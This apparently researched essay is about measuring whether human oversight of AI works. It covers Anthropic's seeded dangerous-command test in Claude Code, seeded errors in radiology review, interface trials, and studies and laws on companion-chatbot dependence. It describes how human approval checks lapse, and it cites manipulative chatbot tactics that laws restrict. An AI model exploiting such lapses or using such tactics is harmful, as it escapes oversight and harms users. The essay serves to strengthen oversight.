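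Coding agents leave more detailed records because they can ask permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

An approval rate of 97% could reflect blind trust, but it would also be appropriate if 97% of the requests were harmless, and Anthropic says most of them probably are. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily show distrust either, since a programmer may turn down a good plan because she has thought of one she prefers. The approval rate also excludes actions that users were never asked to approve, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

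To find out whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. Given the sample size, the true rate for such testers is probably between 12% and 16%. This test provides much better evidence than the approval rate, because approving the dangerous command was always a mistake.

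The 13.6% rate may not hold for programmers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than usual. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A low figure also helped Anthropic's case for its plan to replace most human approvals with an automatic check. The rate could be several times higher among people protecting their own work and still leave many dangerous commands unblocked.

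Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, but people who approve quickly also get through more requests, so the late commands may have gone mostly to people who were never reading closely. Randomly assigning when the dangerous command appears, and counting testers who never reached it, would separate these explanations.

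Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. New users let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For people with 750 or more sessions, the share is above 40%, according to a summary of the same Anthropic study on the website jc-aiwiki. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Treating automatic approval as trust and interruption as distrust would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether experienced users trust the agent more. Most likely, they have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

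Anthropic describes the shift towards automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. In a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it also cautions that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. By default, the agent asks for approval of every action. Selection could also explain some of the shift, because people who distrusted the agent from the start are unlikely to have used it 750 times. The experienced group may therefore have been more trusting all along. Following the same users from their first session would show how much each person changed, and asking them a short question about trust every fifty sessions would show whether their opinion of the agent changed along with their settings.

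## Choosing measures for oversight and deployment decisions

Anthropic's test with a dangerous command measured whether people would stop the agent when it mattered, which was what the company needed to know. Other organisations can choose measures the same way, by writing down the decision they face and then the quantity it depends on before looking for a measure. The table does this for three common decisions.

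| Decision | Quantity needed | Best measure | Supporting measure | Should not decide the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a human reviewer an adequate safeguard? | Share of AI errors stopped, and share of correct output wrongly rejected | Seeded errors in normal work | The same cases reviewed without AI | Trust scores or approval rates |
| Did an interface change improve reliance? | Change in how often people accept right and wrong output | Randomised comparison of the two interfaces | Time per case, confidence in each answer | Average trust or total acceptance |
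| Is a companion product creating harmful dependence? | Number of extra users harmed because of the product | Repeated dependence scale with questions about sleep, relationships and spending, plus a comparison group | Records of use and payments | Hours of use or an average score |

A trust questionnaire isn't the best measure for any of these decisions. It can help explain a result, for example if the radiologists who miss the most errors also think the AI is nearly perfect. But a hospital can't work out from a trust score how many errors will reach its patients.

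### Whether a human reviewer is an adequate safeguard

Suppose an AI drafts a report on every X-ray in a hospital, and a radiologist approves or rejects each draft. The hospital can measure how many AI errors the radiologists stop by placing known AI mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Ordinary cases don't show this because nobody knows which drafts are wrong.

Say the hospital seeds 60 errors in a month and the radiologists catch 45:

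catch rate = seeded errors rejected ÷ seeded errors shown = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If the hospital decided beforehand that its radiologists must catch at least 60% of errors, they have passed. If it decided on 80%, the result is inconclusive, and the hospital needs to test with more seeded errors. A test with about 290 seeded errors would narrow the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate.

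A radiologist who rejected three-quarters of all drafts without reading them would also catch 75% of the errors, so the hospital has to count false rejections too. Suppose the radiologists reject 5% of correct drafts, and the AI writes 10,000 drafts a month, of which 2% are wrong. The radiologists would catch about 150 of the 200 errors and miss 50. They would also reject 490 correct drafts, so fewer than a quarter of the drafts they rejected would contain an error. The hospital could tolerate that many false rejections if each one led to a second look at the draft, but not if each one led to another scan for the patient.

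The hospital also needs to know how the radiologists would do without AI. It could give the same 60 X-rays to similar radiologists with no draft. If they get 54 right (90%), the wrong drafts seem to have lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, though the interval is wide (about 1 to 28). The hospital might then ask radiologists to record a finding before they see the draft. If the group without drafts also gets only 45 right, the X-rays are hard to read, and warning radiologists about over-reliance won't help much.

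The seeded errors should be varied as well as realistic. Walker and colleagues argue that a driver's experience of an automated car depends on the range of situations encountered, not the distance driven. Similarly, the value of a test probably depends on the range of errors it includes, not the number. A test with sixty versions of one mistake shows only how well radiologists catch that mistake. The hospital should also report serious errors separately, because a team that catches 45 of 60 errors could have found every typing error but missed every tumour.

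Walker and colleagues also argue that assessing whether trust fits a system's capabilities gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation than measuring the fit objectively. For example, when a driver gets ready to take over because she expects a takeover request, no score captures what she has understood. This seems right for a designer who wants to know why drivers react late, but a hospital deciding whether its safeguard works still needs the catch rate.

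The results shouldn't be used to rank individual radiologists. If ten radiologists each see six of the seeded errors, and all ten have a true catch rate of 75%, one or two of them will probably catch three or fewer through bad luck.

One test isn't enough either, because reviewers get used to a system that is nearly always right, and an update can change the mistakes it makes. If reviewers caught 75% of 60 seeded errors in January and 60% of another 60 in June, the true change could be anything from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 31. Monthly tests would show a steady decline much more clearly than two isolated ones. The hospital should also run an extra test after each major update.

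### Reviewers who know about the test

Radiologists who know they are being tested this week will read more carefully, and the hospital will overestimate how well its safeguard works. Keeping the programme secret would avoid this but damage the staff's trust in their employer once they found out. A better policy is to tell staff that seeded errors can appear at any time, without saying when. If knowing this makes them more careful all year, the programme improves the safeguard without distorting the measurement, as long as the programme continues.

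Airport security already works this way in many places. Software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test.

Seeded errors should also be rare, so that the AI doesn't seem worse than it is. In the example, 60 seeded errors raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 2.6%, a change few radiologists would notice. Seeding 1,000 errors would raise it to about 11%.

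Staff may learn to recognise the tests, for example because the seeded X-rays are old or the mistakes look artificial. The hospital can ask staff to flag any case they think is a test and check how often they are right. It can also have a second radiologist check a random sample of real drafts. If the team catches 75% of seeded errors but only half of the real errors the second radiologist finds, the seeded errors are too easy to catch.

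A seeded error can harm someone if it affects care outside the test. For example, a radiologist who believes a false report of a bleed might phone a surgeon before anyone can step in. The safest cases to use are those in which treatment ended long ago, with the patient's identity removed. The software should reveal the test as soon as the radiologist decides, and keep the draft out of all patient records. The hospital should keep seeded errors out of emergency work, where even a minute spent on a fake case may delay a real one. It should also name someone who can stop the programme immediately.

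### Trials that test the human and the AI together

Seeded errors show whether people catch an AI's mistakes, but researchers have to compare outcomes to learn whether patients do better when a hospital introduces the AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) did this in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists read some women's mammograms with the help of AI, while two radiologists read each of the others without it.

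Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown 44% less reading work. The percentages are measures of sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed before the next screening)

Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more slow-growing cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed between screenings. Those diagnoses were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI-supported programme finds more cancers at screening, but weaker evidence that it prevents diagnoses between screenings.

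The researchers got these results without measuring trust, which they didn't need to do. A health service can decide whether to adopt the programme based on cancer detection, false alarms and workload, without knowing whether the radiologists liked the AI.

The trial can't show how much the radiologists protected women from the AI's mistakes, though. They might have corrected many errors or added little to a good system. This matters if the health service wants to remove a human reader or install a new version of the AI. Few hospitals could repeat such a large trial after every update, but most could run a round of seeded errors. A sensible hospital would use the published trial to decide whether to adopt the system, and seeded errors to check that its own staff still catch mistakes.

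### Whether an interface change improved reliance

Companies often test a new interface by asking whether users trust the AI more. Walker and colleagues criticize some researchers for still aiming for maximum trust, regardless of what the technology can do.

An interface can also change what people believe about a system without changing what they do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, an early kind of AI adviser. The information helped people judge how often the system was right but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The information would have looked effective if judged by a questionnaire about confidence in the system.

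The best test is to assign users randomly to the old or new interface and compare how often each group accepts correct and incorrect outputs. RAIR and RSR can be used for this comparison when users answer before seeing the advice. Users of ordinary software usually don't answer first, so the company has to compare acceptance rates directly. The table gives invented results for 1,000 outputs per interface.

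| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| All outputs accepted | 87% | 94% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 85% | 89% |

Users of the new interface make more correct decisions, but that figure alone doesn't justify adopting it, because the interface avoids 54 false rejections but lets through 12 more errors. It is worth adopting only if an accepted error does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a false rejection (54 ÷ 12). If a false rejection wastes five minutes and an accepted error takes an hour to fix, the company should keep the old interface.

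The number of wrong outputs usually limits such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 72%, the company needs about 240 wrong outputs per group, or about 2,400 outputs per group if the AI is wrong 10% of the time. It needs more if a few users supply most of the data.

Total acceptance is less misleading when more use clearly leads to better work. In the Army simulator, Ranes and colleagues found that a 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a task score about 1.06 points higher. The aviators chose when to switch the automation on, so their timing may explain part of the difference. Using it more did not make the work feel easier (p = 0.957), so a company that promises a lighter workload should measure workload separately.

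In the same study, aviators who switched automation on unprompted kept it on for longer than those who did so after a prompt. Adding prompts to an interface might therefore increase how often people turn a feature on without much increasing how long they use it. A company can check this by measuring use on the first day after the change and again some weeks later.

### Whether a companion product is creating harmful dependence

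Whether a companion product harms its users is the hardest of the three questions, because dependence and harm can occur separately. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors. More than 20% showed a tendency to depend on AI instead of thinking independently, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI. Neither figure measures how many children were worse off. A child who prefers chatting with AI may have lost friends because of it or had none to begin with.

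The company needs to know how many users suffer harm that they would have avoided without the product, or without a particular feature such as a more affectionate manner. No single measure can show this. A reasonable study would combine:

- a short emotional dependence scale, given when people join and again after one, three and six months;
- questions at the same times about lost sleep, neglected friends or family, and spending they regret or can't afford;
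- a comparison group, such as people randomly assigned to a version without the feature or to a waiting list.

Researchers can use a dependence scale to measure whether dependence is rising, questions about daily life to find out whether users' lives are getting worse, and a comparison group to estimate how much of the change would have happened anyway. Because dependence scales lack justified cutoffs, researchers should define a case of harm before they see the data. For example, they could count a user whose dependence score has risen by at least 2 points and who reports a new problem with sleep, relationships or money. They should still report dependence scores and new problems separately, because someone who is ashamed of depending on a chatbot may admit to losing sleep but not to the dependence that caused it.

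An average can hide a sharp rise in dependence among the few users who matter most. Suppose 10,000 people use an AI companion for six months, and dependence is scored from 1 to 7. For 9,700 of them, true dependence falls by 0.1 points, perhaps as the novelty wears off. For the other 300, it rises by 2 points. The average falls by about 0.04 points, so the company could truthfully report that dependence had gone down on average.

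Counting large individual increases would reveal the problem. If the scale has a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, the typical random error in the difference between two scores is about 0.63 points. A cutoff of a 2-point rise would identify about 150 of the 300 people and only about four of the other 9,700. A 1-point cutoff would identify nearly all of the 300, but also about 400 people whose scores had risen by chance.

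A comparison group makes it possible to estimate from these counts how much harm the feature causes. If 3% of people with the affectionate version meet the definition of harm, compared with 1% of people without it, the feature is probably harming about 2 in every 100 users. A study needs about 770 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The study also has to follow up people who delete the app, since some may have left because it was harming them.

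Records of payments and late-night use are a useful supplement to people's own reports, because people forget or understate both. But the records alone don't establish harm, since someone who chats until two in the morning may work a night shift. The company should use the records to decide whom to ask about sleep and money, and treat the answers as the evidence of harm.

The same study design could test a ban. In July 2026, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, closed services on which users had built their own AI characters. They gave about ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Smaller apps kept running. Judging whether the closures reduced harm would require knowing how the same users were doing before and after, and how many moved to another app.

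### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard or override that output.

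These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, says the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

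Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a catch rate or name a test. A company might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning and an hour of training, which could make reviewers aware of automation bias without making them better at catching errors. Planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch would give much better evidence that oversight is effective, so a company has good reason to do it.

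Laws on companion chatbots have developed faster. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is mainly about suicide and self-harm. It requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Companies must also report annually from 1 July 2027, according to the legislative summary published by the news organisation CalMatters. The reports will include how many times the company referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at detecting danger will make more referrals.

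A second Californian law, SB 1119, limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The law also removes SB 243's separate duties towards users known to be minors, so older summaries that list those duties are out of date.

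CalMatters (2026) reports that from 1 July 2027, companies must assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent child safety audits. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) still describes annual assessments, a requirement from an earlier version of the bill. The risk assessment must summarise "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers. The legislative summary gives no method for evaluating these harms, so much will depend on what auditors accept as evidence.

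New York's law, in force since November 2025, is closer to SB 243. Just Security describes the New York law's main requirements as detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer. Just Security also notes that no American law resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence in adults.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with users, but not customer service or work assistants that don't form such a relationship. The rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives in full in Japanese translation, ban pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. Companies may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.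 If they find that a user is becoming excessively dependent, they must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI.

China's final rules on AI companions require companies to act when they discover that a user is dependent, but set no method or threshold for identifying dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reports that an earlier draft would have required companies to assess users' emotional states and levels of dependence. The mandatory safety assessment covers hours of use, ages and the handling of crises, but Just Security notes that it has no separate category for emotional dependence. A company that doesn't look for dependence may therefore have little to report.

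The one precise number in the final rules is for continuous use. Every two hours, the service must remind the user how long they have been using it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. Either way, someone who turns to a chatbot for twenty minutes every time they feel lonely would not get the reminder.

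Compliance with Oregon's and Washington's laws will be easier to check. From January 2027, they will restrict specific tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which a chatbot pretends to feel abandoned. An auditor can pose as a teenager, try to say goodbye a hundred times and count the manipulative replies. This test can't replace a study of harm, because it measures the chatbot's behavior rather than how users feel. But an auditor can run it before release, when there are no users to study.

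Companies that look for dependence or suicidal thoughts have to examine private conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that SB 243 may lead them to process and keep sensitive information about mental health, which could conflict with existing privacy duties. China's rules also limit such data. A company generally can't give conversations to a third party unless the users clearly consent, so outside researchers studying dependence in chat logs will usually have to ask users first.

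### Monitoring operators continuously

Seeded errors and surveys take weeks to produce results, but a pilot who has stopped checking the automation may need help within seconds. This is the strongest argument for continuous sensing. Ranes and colleagues note that trust measures often feed into the automation itself, which requires continuous data. They suggest that software could monitor factors such as workload, use them to predict trust and performance, and adjust the automation before performance suffers.

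In the study's own results, the aviators' behaviour was related to their reported workload but not to their trust. This favours a simpler design, in which software could respond to high workload, or to a pilot who hasn't looked at the altitude for two minutes, without estimating her trust.

Estimates of trust from bodily signals are also too inaccurate for most workplaces, and frequent checks multiply the errors. A system that checked an operator once a minute and wrongly detected excessive trust in only 2% of checks would give about ten false warnings per eight-hour shift.

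Privacy is a separate objection, and more accurate measurement would strengthen it. Heart rate and sweating can reveal illness or anxiety as well as a reaction to a machine, and employees can't freely refuse a sensor that their employer requires. An employer might introduce the sensors for safety and later use the recordings to decide whom to promote. Operators who expect this may change their behaviour, for example by staring at a gauge without reading it.

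In the EU, such a system may be illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules doesn't affect it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this amendment also added new prohibited categories.

It isn't clear whether trust counts as an emotion under the Act. The Act's introductory text includes anger, sadness and satisfaction among its examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as fatigue. An employer could argue that trust is an attitude, so it falls outside the ban. But Ranes and colleagues call trust "an emotional construct", and many sensors estimate it by first inferring calm or stress, so a regulator could easily disagree.

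The safety exception would probably cover a system that helps prevent a plane crash, but not one that checks whether office workers trust a chatbot enough. Even a permitted system would generally count as high-risk if it infers emotions from biometric data, and would have to meet the postponed requirements when they take effect. Recording whether a radiologist opened an X-ray before approving the draft is much less likely to fall under the ban, because it doesn't infer her feelings.

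Such records are still a form of surveillance, as are seeded errors. An employer can limit the intrusion by showing each person's results only to that person, deleting them after a fixed period and giving managers only the figures for the whole team. The hospital would lose little by accepting those limits, because six seeded errors per radiologist are too few to compare individuals.
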